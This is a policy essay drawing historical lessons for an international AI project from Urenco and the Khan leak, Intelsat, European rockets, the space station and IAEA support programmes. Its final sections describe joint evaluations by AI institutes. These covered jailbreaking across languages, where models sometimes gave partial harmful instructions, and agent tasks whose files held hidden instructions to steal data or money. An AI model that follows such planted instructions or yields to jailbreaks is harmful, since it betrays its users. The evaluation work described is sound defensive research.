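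A Joint Committee of the three governments supervised the centrifuge project. Each government had one vote and decisions had to be unanimous, so each could veto exports, licences and the transfer of information to other countries. The committee could also give the companies binding instructions. Government control therefore did not depend on who owned the shares. When the Dutch government decided in 2013 to sell its one-third stake, Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that any sale would have to happen within a corporate structure based on the treaty.

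The members also promised not to help any state without nuclear weapons acquire them, including West Germany and the Netherlands, which were themselves members. The enterprise was not allowed to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. Unlike the 1958 agreement, Almelo combined shared capability with limits on its use. The limits were easier to accept because the partners wanted fuel for power stations and none of them had to give up an existing weapon.

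The United States, which had dominated the field, eventually became interested in Urenco's technology. In the 1992 Treaty of Washington, reproduced in *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012), the three governments and the United States set a framework for a joint venture on American soil that would use the European process. The three countries had developed technology that the United States was willing to import, though it took more than twenty years.

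### How Khan got the designs

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined FDO in 1972, a Dutch engineering company that was a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. Under the three countries' rules, nobody from another country could see confidential centrifuge information without the Joint Committee's express agreement. No one asked the committee about Khan, as Norman Lamont, a junior energy minister, told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1979).

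*Part 1* (2021) of a series of posts on Khan summarises a British government file about what he was able to see. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge that Urenco was going to produce at Almelo. He was allowed to take documents home, where his wife also translated some. People saw him with a writing pad in the production area, and he asked colleagues to photograph drawings. His superiors took him off centrifuge work in 1975 after concerns about his behaviour, and he returned to Pakistan that year. From there he kept writing to Urenco staff and contractors for more information.

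The file does not suggest that Khan took the job to spy. India's nuclear test in 1974 may have changed his mind. The British officials who compiled the file had reason to stress Dutch mistakes, but the official Dutch inquiry was also damaging. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport* reports that the inquiry could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secrets or passed them on, but found it plausible that Pakistan had obtained them through him. The campaign group Stop Wapenhandel reports that, according to the unpublished version of the inquiry, he had access to a newer centrifuge that the public version left out.

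The Dutch authorities did not tell their partners about the breach until long afterwards. Britain asked for a full report in April 1979, after stories appeared in the press. According to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*, Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister in 1975, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him. If Lubbers remembered correctly, an outside government knew about the suspicions years before the two partner governments whose secrets were at risk. In 1983 a Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison, but an appeal court overturned the conviction because of procedural mistakes.

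Pakistan still had to build the machines. It bought 6,200 steel tubes and inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. Britain placed export controls on some inverters in November 1978. Tam Dalyell, the member of Parliament who pressed the government on the affair, argued that Britain might have acted much earlier if it had known what the Dutch knew. Dutch officials told their parliament that by 2004 the technology had apparently spread to Libya and North Korea as well as Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*.

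The weakness was in how the three governments had divided responsibility. They agreed on minimum standards together, but each applied them in its own territory and decided alone whether to investigate or prosecute a leak, so every partner was exposed to mistakes by the others that it couldn't correct. Cooperation had also created the opportunity for the leak, because the Dutch needed someone to translate German designs. The affair shows that a rule requiring unanimous consent gives no protection if the people hiring at a subcontractor never ask for it. It doesn't show that a joint project is always less secure, since national programmes leak too.

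The partners kept the system after 1979. They concluded that the rules were adequate in principle, strengthened the monitoring of how each country applied them, and required regular reports to the Joint Committee. A joint AI project would need such checks from the start, because someone who stole a model's weights could use them as soon as they had enough chips. Pakistan needed a long industrial effort to use Khan's information, and its purchases gave other governments chances to notice and interfere.

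### Why neither partnership became a general body

Britain had built a bomb and the Urenco partners had developed centrifuges before they negotiated, and each gained a better position than a customer would have had. Both arrangements stayed small because they involved sharing secrets. The United States did not want to spread weapon designs, and Congress limited full exchange to allies that already had advanced programmes. Britain would have gained nothing from including more countries, since its access was valuable partly because other allies lacked it.

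The Urenco governments said from the beginning that they were ready to work with other countries, and they held informal talks with Italy and Belgium, which had expressed interest. They started with only the three countries whose technology was well advanced, because they wanted to begin quickly. Each additional member would have brought another veto and more people to vet. When the French company Areva adopted the centrifuge process in the 2000s, the UK and its two partners made a separate agreement with France and left the original treaty in place.

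Neither partnership needed every dangerous state to join. The 1958 agreement was useful to Britain and the United States whatever the Soviet Union did, and Urenco could sell fuel without governing anyone else's centrifuges. The Urenco partners relied on two existing bodies for inspection, the European Atomic Energy Community and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A few capable states could probably found a joint AI laboratory in the same way, but they would need a separate arrangement for the states outside it.

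## Satellites, launchers and the space station

Urenco's three governments took equal shares in a technology that each had already developed. Joint space projects of the same period began less equally, because one state usually had rockets or experience that the others needed. The later history of these projects' terms helps in judging how long a technological lead gives a state leverage in negotiations.

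### Intelsat's first terms

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites, and its Western allies had no rocket that could launch one. President Kennedy wanted a global satellite network as a quick win in the space race and a way to reach developing countries before the Soviet Union did. His government also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a private system that would mainly serve rich countries. In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, and told it to set up a global system with other countries. Pelton (2025) describes American aerospace firms as a key resource for the venture.

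European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), but realised that their technology was too far behind. Instead, they negotiated as a bloc for the best deal they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. In August 1964 these governments signed interim agreements that created Intelsat, an international organisation that would own the satellites.

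Each member's quota set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The treaty, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1966), gives Comsat 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Comsat therefore owed $122 million of the planned $200 million budget. Later members could take no more than 17% between them, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6%.

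Comsat could pass ordinary decisions alone, and the other members, with 39% of the vote between them, could not outvote it. Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, or 73.5% while Comsat held 61%. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5%, so Comsat needed some European support. If the committee was still deadlocked after 60 days on certain decisions about the first global system, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points, which those three countries could supply. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

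Comsat also managed Intelsat. It recommended the type of satellite, prepared the budgets and chose most contractors, although the members' committee had to approve any contract above $500,000. Partners received satellite service, a return on their investment and the right to own their ground stations. They could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts in the joint system without paying royalties, except inventions related to launchers.

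The American government used its control of launchers to protect this arrangement. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (1967) let officials refuse critical technology, including launches, to countries that would use it in ways that conflicted with a single global system. The policy did not cover ground stations or ordinary scientific publications. Partners could therefore learn how to use satellites, and to some extent how to build them, without learning how to launch them.

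### How the partners reduced American control

To get these terms quickly, the Americans promised to negotiate permanent ones later. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink. The Europeans could therefore hope for a better deal, and the American negotiators tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The interim period was supposed to end by January 1970, but the permanent agreement did not take effect until February 1973.

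The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) tied each member's investment to its actual use of the system. It changed the balance of control in four ways:

- No member of the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, however much its country used the satellites.
- The board could take a major decision with two-thirds of the votes and the support of at least four governors. It could also do so if all but three governors agreed, whatever their share of the votes.
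- Comsat became a contractor for six years, after which Intelsat's own director general would take over the management.
- An assembly with one vote per country would consider general policy.

The second change ended the American veto. With 40% of the votes, the American governor could still prevent a two-thirds majority, but needed three allies on a board of about 20 to stop the others from using the alternative route. The headquarters stayed in Washington.

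Members also gained more freedom to build competing satellites. They had to consult Intelsat about technical problems and any "significant economic harm" to the global system, but its assembly could only make a recommendation. They didn't have to consult Intelsat about satellites used solely for national security. Domestic satellite systems began to compete with Intelsat in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001.

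European capability helped bring about these changes. In 1967 France and West Germany merged their national programmes to build two communications satellites called Symphonie. The CIA memorandum *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* (December 1970) reported that Intelsat's members had accepted regional systems in principle under mounting pressure from the project's backers, other European countries and Japan. Much as with nuclear latency, Symphonie gave its sponsors some leverage before either satellite had flown, because it might soon produce a rival system.

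The memorandum also reported that companies outside the United States received no share of Intelsat's contracts for its first generation of satellites, but between 28% and 37% for the fourth. France and Germany had hoped that Symphonie would give their firms the skills to win this work. However, the 1964 terms required Comsat to spread contracts among members when bids were comparable, so Symphonie may not explain the whole increase. The promise to renegotiate also mattered, because without it the Americans could have kept their majority even as Europe's technology improved.

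### Intelsat as a model for AGI

Forethought presents Intelsat as a complement to the Manhattan Project and CERN, the usual models for an international AGI project, without claiming that it is clearly better than either. It expects people to use AGI mainly for commercial purposes, and satellites were commercially valuable as well as strategically important. Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969, eight years after Kennedy first publicly committed to the system. By starting with a small group and interim terms, the United States got from the 1962 law to a signed agreement in only two years. Weighted voting kept the United States in charge while giving its allies some influence, and Forethought's later treaty draft borrows this arrangement.

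The American government also used Intelsat to change the type of satellite being developed. AT&T had been working on satellites in medium orbits, which moved across the sky and required expensive ground stations. Intelsat instead used satellites that stay above one point on the equator and could serve poorer countries more cheaply. Forethought suggests that a joint AI project could likewise favour safer and more beneficial systems.

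Forethought lists several differences between AGI and satellites. AGI would have far more important military uses, which would make governments less willing to share it. The government was the main developer of early satellite technology and controlled every launcher, whereas private companies lead in AI. The United States depends more on its allies for chips than it did for satellites, which would improve the allies' terms but might also slow the negotiations.

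These differences make Intelsat only weak evidence that followers can use capability as leverage. Forethought points out that the United States chose an international system without substantial pressure from its partners and before it had a serious plan for one. It wanted to win over developing countries, and a purely American network would have defeated that purpose. The United States also expected its lead to shrink, so it gave up little by promising to share control later. An AI leader that expects to pull further ahead would have much less reason to make the same promise.

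Intelsat has a further limitation as a safety model. Its members wanted one global system mainly to keep it profitable, and a competing satellite threatened only revenue, so they could accept a duty to consult in place of a single system. A joint AI project that bans dangerous training runs elsewhere could not let its members proceed after an unfavourable recommendation, nor could it exempt all military systems.

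A commenter on a forum copy of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* suspected that a multilateral project would find it hard, if not impossible, to stop the technology from spreading. Intelsat avoided part of this problem by leaving launcher technology out of what its members shared. A project that gave its members access to models on guarded computers, but not to the weights, would follow the same approach.

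### Blue Streak and the European rocket

Britain cancelled its Blue Streak missile in April 1960, partly because it took too long to fuel to survive a surprise attack. It then offered the rocket to other European governments as the first stage of a satellite launcher. This would salvage some of the money already spent, and it suited a government that was about to apply to join the European Economic Community.

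Blue Streak was close to flying, and no other Western European country had a rocket of its size. But Britain's lead depended partly on American technology. Rolls-Royce built the engines from a Rocketdyne design, according to The Space Review.

Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Australia founded the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO). Britain supplied the first stage of the Europa rocket, France the second and West Germany the third, while Italy built the test satellite. Australia provided the launch site at Woomera, where the British stage made its first test flight on 5 June 1964 (ESA, *Fifty years since first ELDO launch*, 2014).

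Each government wanted experience for its own industry as well as a shared rocket. France could use its work on the second stage to prepare to build nuclear missiles, according to Inventing Europe's *Europa 2 as collection of national projects*. National governments managed the contracts for their own stages, and ELDO's small secretariat had little power over them. No organisation had both the authority and the technical staff to make the stages work as one rocket.

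The British stage performed well, but no Europa rocket put a satellite into orbit. Britain and Italy withdrew from the programme in 1969. France and Germany then paid 90% of the cost of an improved version, Europa II, according to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info. They still depended on Britain for the first stage, though Britain had lost interest in the project.

Europa II flew once, from French Guiana on 5 November 1971, and exploded two and a half minutes after take-off. Inventing Europe's *Europe goes up with a bang* reports that investigators blamed the way the parts fitted together, not the parts themselves. France and Germany had similar trouble with Symphonie. They had agreed to divide the contracts equally, and the CIA memorandum reported that rearranging assignments to keep this balance caused repeated delays. By 1970 the programme's expected cost had risen from $40 million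 to almost $130 million, and its first launch had slipped by more than three years.

ELDO's history suggests that a state can bring others into a project by offering something they lack, but can't rely on that offer to keep the project together. Britain's rocket stage was useful to its partners, but Britain got no lasting influence from it and eventually left. An AI project in which each country built one component of a model could have the same problem, especially if safety depended on how the components behaved together.

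### Symphonie and the case for Ariane

France and Germany designed the Symphonie satellites to fit on Europa II, and removed one of the three transmitting antennas to save weight. When the rocket failed, they had to turn to the United States. The American government agreed to launch the satellites on condition that France and Germany used them only for experiments, not commercial service. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* says that the satellites were originally designed to compete with Intelsat. American rockets put them into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975.

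This experience is the standard explanation for Ariane, the European rocket that followed. Airbus' *Bringing the world together with European telecommunications* refers to a "catch" that influenced Europe's decisions on space for years. The dates complicate this explanation slightly, because European governments approved Ariane in July 1973, more than a year before the first Symphonie launch, when they had not yet seen the restriction in operation.

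But they knew about the American attitude much earlier. By the CIA's account, France and Germany at first described Symphonie as purely experimental to qualify for American technical help, then privately admitted that they wanted a working communications system. In 1970 they failed to obtain several important parts from American manufacturers. The White House's *Policy Concerning US Cooperation with the European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO)* (1966) shows that the Americans had also offered that year to help ELDO itself, subject to their policies on communications satellites and missiles. The conditions on Symphonie are therefore best seen as the clearest example of a policy that had already given Europe a reason to build its own rocket. France's wish for an independent launcher and the failure of Europa were other reasons.

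Ariane had a clearer chain of command than ELDO. France paid more than 60% of the development cost, and its space agency managed the whole rocket. Firms in the other countries still received contracts in proportion to their governments' contributions, according to SpaceDaily's *Thirty five years of Ariane*. Ariane first flew successfully in December 1979. The comparison suggests that weak central control harmed ELDO more than the division of work by country did.

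Intelsat became an important Ariane customer. The person who proposed Arianespace, the company that would sell Ariane launches, recalls in Via Satellite that an early Intelsat order made the idea more credible. Arianespace claimed in its launch kit for a 2007 flight that Ariane had launched more than 60% of the Intelsat satellites then in service. The United States also helped Ariane by moving its commercial launches to the Space Shuttle, which stopped flying for more than two years after the Challenger accident in 1986.

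The American restrictions protected Intelsat from a commercial Symphonie service, but by the mid-1980s Europe was competing with the United States to sell launches. An AI leader that restricts access to its models could expect customers with enough money and skill to respond similarly, by building their own.

### Europe, Japan and Canada on the space station

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage mentions the International Space Station and Intelsat as interesting analogies for a joint AI project. Ronald Reagan announced the station in January 1984 and invited American allies to take part. The United States, Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed the founding agreement in 1988.

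NASA, the American space agency, would provide the core of the station, most of its power and the Shuttle flights to assemble it. Europe and Japan would each add a laboratory, and Canada a robotic arm. Each partner paid for its own equipment and kept ownership of it. Partners generally settled their debts to one another with goods and services, so most of their money went to companies at home.

Europe and Japan each kept 51% of the research space in their own laboratories on the space station and gave almost all the rest to NASA in return for power, cooling and transport. Under the final arrangements, NASA receives about 77% of the crew time and other shared resources outside the Russian part of the station. Japan receives 12.8%, Europe 8.3% and Canada 2.3%. NASA also led the management and could usually make the decision when the partners failed to agree.

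These terms gave the allies a permanent place in orbit for a fraction of the cost of a station, but little protection from American politics. Congress and successive administrations forced NASA to redesign the station several times after its partners had committed to it. When the United States decided to bring in Russia, it negotiated the main terms with Moscow before the allies issued a formal joint invitation in December 1993.

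### What Russia brought and what it received

Russia could offer much more than the allies. Soviet crews had lived on space stations since 1971, and the current station, Mir, had been in orbit since 1986. Russia's Soyuz capsules could carry crews and then stay docked for months as lifeboats, and its Progress cargo ships could deliver fuel. Russia had also built much of the core module for a successor to Mir, but it was short of money. The American station had so little political support that in June 1993 the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it.

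NASA agreed to pay Russia $400 million over four years, mainly for Shuttle visits to Mir, long stays there by American astronauts and early work on the new station. It also paid more than $200 million for Zarya, the new station's first module, which a Russian company built and the United States owned. Russia paid for Zvezda, which contained the early living quarters, and delivered it about two years late because of money problems. Russia kept its part of the station for its own use, a better position than Europe or Japan had obtained.

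The American government also wanted Russia to stop spreading missile technology. In 1991 Glavkosmos, a Soviet space agency, agreed to sell India cryogenic rocket engines, which burn extremely cold liquid fuel, and the technology to make them. The United States said the sale broke the rules of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of governments that restrict such exports, and imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian agencies in 1992.

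In July 1993 Russia agreed to supply finished engines but not the technology to make them. On 2 September the two governments signed agreements on the space station, on missile exports and on letting Russia launch a limited number of Western commercial satellites. Russia formally joined the export control regime in 1995.

Of the space projects, Russia's entry into the space station comes closest to the bargain a safe actor would want, because Russia accepted limits on dangerous exports as it gained a place in a joint project. It is hard to say how much the station itself contributed, since Russia also wanted cash, commercial launches and an end to the threat of further sanctions. American leverage was unusually high because Russia's economy was in crisis. The concession was also narrow, since Russia had to change one contract and follow export rules but could keep its own missiles.

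Indian critics pointed out that cryogenic fuel is difficult to store and so poorly suited to missiles, and argued that the United States was protecting its launch business. The deal only delayed India, which launched a rocket with a Russian cryogenic engine in 2001 and succeeded with one of its own in January 2014.

Russia's entry into the space station project did not end the dispute over exports. American officials continued to accuse Russian organisations of helping Iran's missile programme, and in 2000 Congress restricted NASA's payments to Russia for the station. After the Shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the station depended on Soyuz to carry its crews, and in 2005 Congress made an exception so that NASA could buy seats. From the Shuttle's retirement in 2011 until an American company's capsule carried a crew in 2020, Soyuz was NASA's only way to send astronauts to the station. The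 price rose to more than $80 million a seat. By then Russia could have interrupted American access to a station that the United States had led and largely paid for.

### China outside the station

China never became a partner in the space station. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from using its funds to cooperate directly with the Chinese government or Chinese companies without specific permission. Supporters of the ban worried about espionage, military use of space technology and human rights.

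China launched the first module of its own permanent station, Tiangong, in 2021 and completed the basic structure in 2022. It had approved a human spaceflight programme with a station as its long-term goal in 1992, so its exclusion from the International Space Station did not create the ambition. But exclusion removed a possible alternative to a separate station and left the United States with no shared project through which to ask China for limits.

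### Where control shifted

Control depended more on the asset that the leader held back, or that only one partner could supply, than on formal ownership shares.

| Case | What the leader controlled | What it offered | What partners gained | Did control shift later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat | American launchers and most satellite technology | Service and part-ownership | Votes, contracts and technical data, but not launcher technology | Yes. The 1971 agreement capped the American vote and ended Comsat's management role |
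| ELDO | Britain's nearly finished Blue Streak | The first stage of a joint rocket | Work and experience for national industries | Yes. Britain left, and France and Germany paid for most of Europa II |
| Symphonie | American launchers | Launches for experimental use | Two satellites in orbit | Yes. Ariane gave Europe its own launcher |
| Station: Europe, Japan and Canada | The station's core, power and Shuttle flights | Transport and a share of resources | Laboratories or research time, and flights for astronauts | Very little |
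| Station: Russia | American money, the Shuttle and access to Western markets | Payment and a place in the project | Its own segment and work for its space industry | Yes. NASA depended on Soyuz from 2011 to 2020 |

Europe's two experiences differ because it built a replacement for the American launcher but not for the American spacecraft that carried crews. It planned a small spaceplane called Hermes but cancelled it in the early 1990s because of its cost. European astronauts still had to fly with the Americans or the Russians, and Europe's share of the station stayed small.

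The comparison with AI depends on which asset a leader withholds. Europe needed about 15 years to get from Blue Streak's first flight to Ariane's, but the rocket it was trying to match changed slowly enough that Ariane was still useful. An AI model that took that long to develop would be useless, because competitors may match a leading model within a year. Large supplies of advanced chips are more like a launcher, since they take years to replace and a country needs them for every new model.

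## How safety research moves from national laboratories to international bodies

In the joint space projects, the leading state usually provided a service without sharing its rocket technology. Safety research should be easier to share, because a government benefits when its rivals have fewer accidents. But safety research ranges from published papers to sessions with unreleased models, and some of it is much riskier to share.

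### Five things a laboratory can share

A national laboratory can pass on five things, listed here from the easiest to share to the hardest:

1. Published methods, such as a paper on how to test a model for a dangerous skill
2. Software and instruments that put a method into practice
3. Trained people
4. Test results for particular systems
5. Access to the systems themselves

A laboratory that publishes a method can still use it and has no further obligation to readers. Software and instruments are harder to share because recipients need manuals, repairs and updates. Working code can also reveal more about a laboratory's own systems than a paper does.

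Trained people are scarcer than software, and a laboratory that lends an expert to an international body has to do without that person at home. Experts also know things that nobody has written down, some of them secret. A. Q. Khan, for example, was able to take a great deal of secret information about centrifuges from a job translating documents.

Test results are harder to share than experts because they often concern a model that someone else owns. An expert can teach a method abroad without naming any company's product, but a test result identifies a model and its faults. If a result lists ways to get past the model's safeguards, attackers could use them until the developer fixes the weaknesses.

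Access to a model is the hardest thing to share because the owner can't know in advance what a tester will find. Sharing a test result reveals one finding, but a tester with access can keep running new tests. If access includes the model's weights, the tester could also copy the model.

The order has exceptions. Anyone can test an open-weight model and publish the results, and a company may let foreign testers use a model briefly even if a government would not release a classified report about it.

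### Who pays for the IAEA's instruments

When the IAEA opened in 1957, most of the instruments its inspectors would later use did not exist. The agency says it has never had the money to develop them alone, so it relies on member states for equipment, materials and expertise.

The United States set up the first support programme in 1977. Congress authorised $5 million over five years for research and development for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Evolution of a safeguards support program* reports that the agency's needs were much larger than expected and that the United States allocated more than $20 million in that time. Around 1990 the American contribution was $6.9 million a year, which Kessler and Reisnan, in *IAEA Safeguards and Technical Support Programs*, put at 10% of the safeguards department's budget. The contribution reached $11.2 million in 2002.

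Brookhaven National Laboratory's *U.S. Support Program to IAEA Safeguards* describes a programme in which the agency asks for help with a problem and an office at Brookhaven, in New York State, manages the response. The programme pays companies, consultants and national laboratories to develop equipment, software and procedures. It also pays for "cost-free experts", who work at the agency's headquarters in Vienna without drawing on its budget. A committee from the State, Energy and Defense departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approves the funding, so American officials decide which of the agency's requests to pay for.

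This work has helped inspectors measure nuclear material without destroying it, monitor sites remotely and look for traces of nuclear activity in the environment. The agency could not have done as much with promises of cooperation alone.

Other countries followed, and the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes* lists 24 active programmes. These provide money, laboratories and places to train, and help the agency run more than 90 courses a year. Russia has a programme, and China joined in 2007, so rivals of the United States contribute to the same inspection system. Donors benefit because their staff gain experience in Vienna and work directly with the agency's specialists.

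Donors make no annual commitment, however, so the agency can't be sure of their help. In 2015, according to IAEA figures, it spent €130.7 million on safeguards from its regular budget and €27.0 million from outside it, about 17% of the total. WTTL's *GAO Report Highlights Funding Pressures at IAEA*, on a study by the US Congress's audit office, says that the regular budget does not grow faster than inflation and that agency policy forbids using outside money for inspectors' salaries. That policy presumably protects inspectors from donors' influence, but it also means that donations can pay for more detectors but not for more inspectors.

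### Learning to inspect at Los Alamos

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, later became a main source of tools and skills for the International Atomic Energy Agency. The physicist Bob Keepin returned to Los Alamos in 1966 after two years at the agency and started a safeguards research programme. He worked on nondestructive assay, which identifies and measures nuclear material from the radiation it gives off. Previously, inspectors had to send samples to a laboratory.

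Los Alamos also needed the instruments to keep track of nuclear material in its own research, according to *50th Anniversary of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program* (Summerscales, 2026). In 1971 it designed a battery-powered detector the size of a briefcase that could find nuclear material and measure uranium enrichment. The IAEA used the detector as a standard instrument for many years. The agency's software for analysing neutron measurements also began as Los Alamos code. These cases support the last step in the strategy's argument, that domestic safety work can become common property, although the work began with one scientist who already knew what inspectors needed.

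The laboratory taught its first course on portable instruments to 20 people in 1973. IAEA inspectors began attending in 1974, and Los Alamos started a dedicated course for them in 1980. Summerscales reports that new inspectors have since had to spend two weeks there during their first year, but *50 years of the Safeguards and Security Technology Training Program at LANL* says that "nearly every" new inspector has taken part. More than 1,000 have completed the training. They practise on real plutonium and uranium, under people who developed the equipment or know it very well.

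The American support programme funds this kind of training, among other things. Inspectors learn to take reliable measurements themselves. While a detector collects data, the instructors learn from the inspectors what goes wrong in the field.

The agency still sends its people to Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, because few places can give foreigners access to such a range of nuclear material without hours of security checks. It has gained skilled inspectors, but it cannot reproduce the course whenever it wants. Los Alamos has also published a 700-page open-access manual on the subject, but its continued teaching of the courses suggests that reading is not enough.

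### Working with Russia's laboratories

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian institutes held large amounts of uranium and plutonium, and some could no longer pay their staff properly. Soviet security had relied heavily on guards and closed cities, which gave poor protection against theft by employees. American and Russian weapons scientists began visiting one another's laboratories in 1992, and by 1994 they were working directly together to improve security.

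The American government paid for most of this work, mainly through the Energy Department and, at first, the Defense Department. The Americans supplied radiation monitors for gates, tamper-evident seals, accounting software and training. Russian institutes could then measure and track their material more reliably, and Russian firms learned to make some of the equipment. Russian staff did much of the installation, which limited what the Americans saw of the Russian sites.

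The receiving bodies here were national institutes, so this case is only indirect evidence about international ones. It does show that two countries with nuclear weapons aimed at each other could share practical security measures. The United States had a reason to pay, since material stolen in Russia could have been used in a bomb against an American city.

The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, describes more than two decades of cooperation between the United States and Russia in *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*. It credits both this cooperation and each country's own efforts with improving security. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the two governments ended most of the joint work. The equipment stayed, but American specialists could no longer check whether anyone maintained it.

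### When rivals can share safety technology

In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies technology and great-power competition, examined why the United States had shared nuclear safety and security technology with rivals in some cases but not in others. A government will share only if it wants its rival's weapons to be safer, but in Ding's account the nature of the technology also matters.

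Scientists can share a simple technology as a general idea and leave the recipient's engineers to work out the details. Sharing a complex one requires tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by working together. The two sides have to discuss how the device fits into real weapons, and either may reveal more than it intended. Ding argues that sharing complex technology therefore depends on scientists who already trust each other.

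His example is the permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents people from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Early versions in the 1960s were fairly simple. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that the Soviet government would hear about it. A Soviet engineer could learn from the speech why such a lock was useful without learning how an American warhead worked.

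Later locks were built deep into the weapon and interacted with its firing system, so an American explaining how to install one would have had to discuss the warhead's design. After September 2001 the United States helped Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons but held back its own advanced locks. Pakistan also worried that an American device might contain a hidden way of disabling its weapons.

Ding's explanation fits these cases well, but there are few of them and the United States was the supplier each time. Political relations and contact between scientists also tended to improve together, as they did with Russia in the 1990s, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

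AI safety methods vary in the same way. A government can tell a rival which tests its models must pass before release, and even publish the tests, without revealing how any model works. But a monitor that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception has to be tailored to that model, so helping a rival set one up could mean discussing how both sides build and train their systems. Open software avoids part of Pakistan's worry, since the recipient can read the code before running it.

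### Testing software anyone can use

Britain's AI Security Institute released its testing software, Inspect, in May 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. An Inspect test has three main parts: a set of tasks, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a scorer that marks the answers. Two institutes that run the same test with the same settings can compare their results without rewriting each other's code.

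Britain paid for the development, and users pay for their own staff and computing. Singapore offers a similar free toolkit called Moonshot. The international network of AI safety institutes, now called NAAIMES, included both in its July 2026 guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide lists them as software that comes with many public tests already installed.

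Once an institute has the software, it still has to decide what to test and how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities. According to the guide, testers learn little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. Inspect has made it easier for a new institute to start testing, but experienced testers may still get very different results from the same model.

### The institute network

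The United States launched the network in November 2024 with nine other members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and Britain. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* describes the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and says Britain took over as coordinator.

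Members of the network may find it easier to agree on measurement than on safety, because a government can accept a testing method without accepting limits on what it builds. But they don't all want the same thing from the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), a US government statement, says that US participation aims to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

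The members published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. They completed their first full guide, the one that names Inspect and Moonshot, around a meeting in Seoul in July. It explains how to choose tests, run them and correct errors, but covers only existing automated tests. It does not cover attempts to break safeguards, tests of AI agents, or studies of whether a model helps people carry out harmful tasks, which are among the tests that a project concerned with catastrophic misuse would need most. The network plans to focus particularly on agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

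### Three joint tests

The members have also tested models together, mainly to improve their testing methods. The scores therefore matter less than what the institutes learned about testing.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Several | General knowledge, use of different languages, and made-up answers about a supplied text |
| Second, on languages | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Up to 699 prompts per language, on five kinds of harm |
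| Third, on agents | Two unnamed models, one closed and one open-weight, for leaks and fraud | 9 | 158 tasks on leaks and fraud, plus separate cybersecurity tests |

Singapore, Britain and the United States ran the first exercise as a trial. In the second, Singapore ran the main tests, and other members translated prompts and judged answers in languages their staff knew. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules). Another AI model marked every answer as acceptable or not, and people checked its judgments.

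Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that safeguards generally worked slightly worse in other languages than in English. The results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones, and protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In some languages, including Malay and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. An automated grader could easily miss this, and the institutes concluded that people still needed to check its work.

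These differences are only indicative, since the researchers used one run per language and had few human judges for most languages. Poor translation may also explain part of the gap. A harmful request that sounds natural in English may confuse a model when translators render it word for word and keep the English names.

For the third exercise, Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud and Britain led the cybersecurity tests. In the leak and fraud tests, the agents' tools were simulated, so a successful fraud harmed nobody. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the request was innocent, but a file contained hidden instructions to steal data or money. The rest were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting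 a list of messages that included a password.

The institutes had to work to agree on what counted as safe. They passed an agent that refused a harmful request but failed one that refused an innocent request, even if the refusal prevented a leak. They also applied lessons from the language tests, using two AI graders instead of one and asking human judges to record whether an agent's explanation matched its actions.

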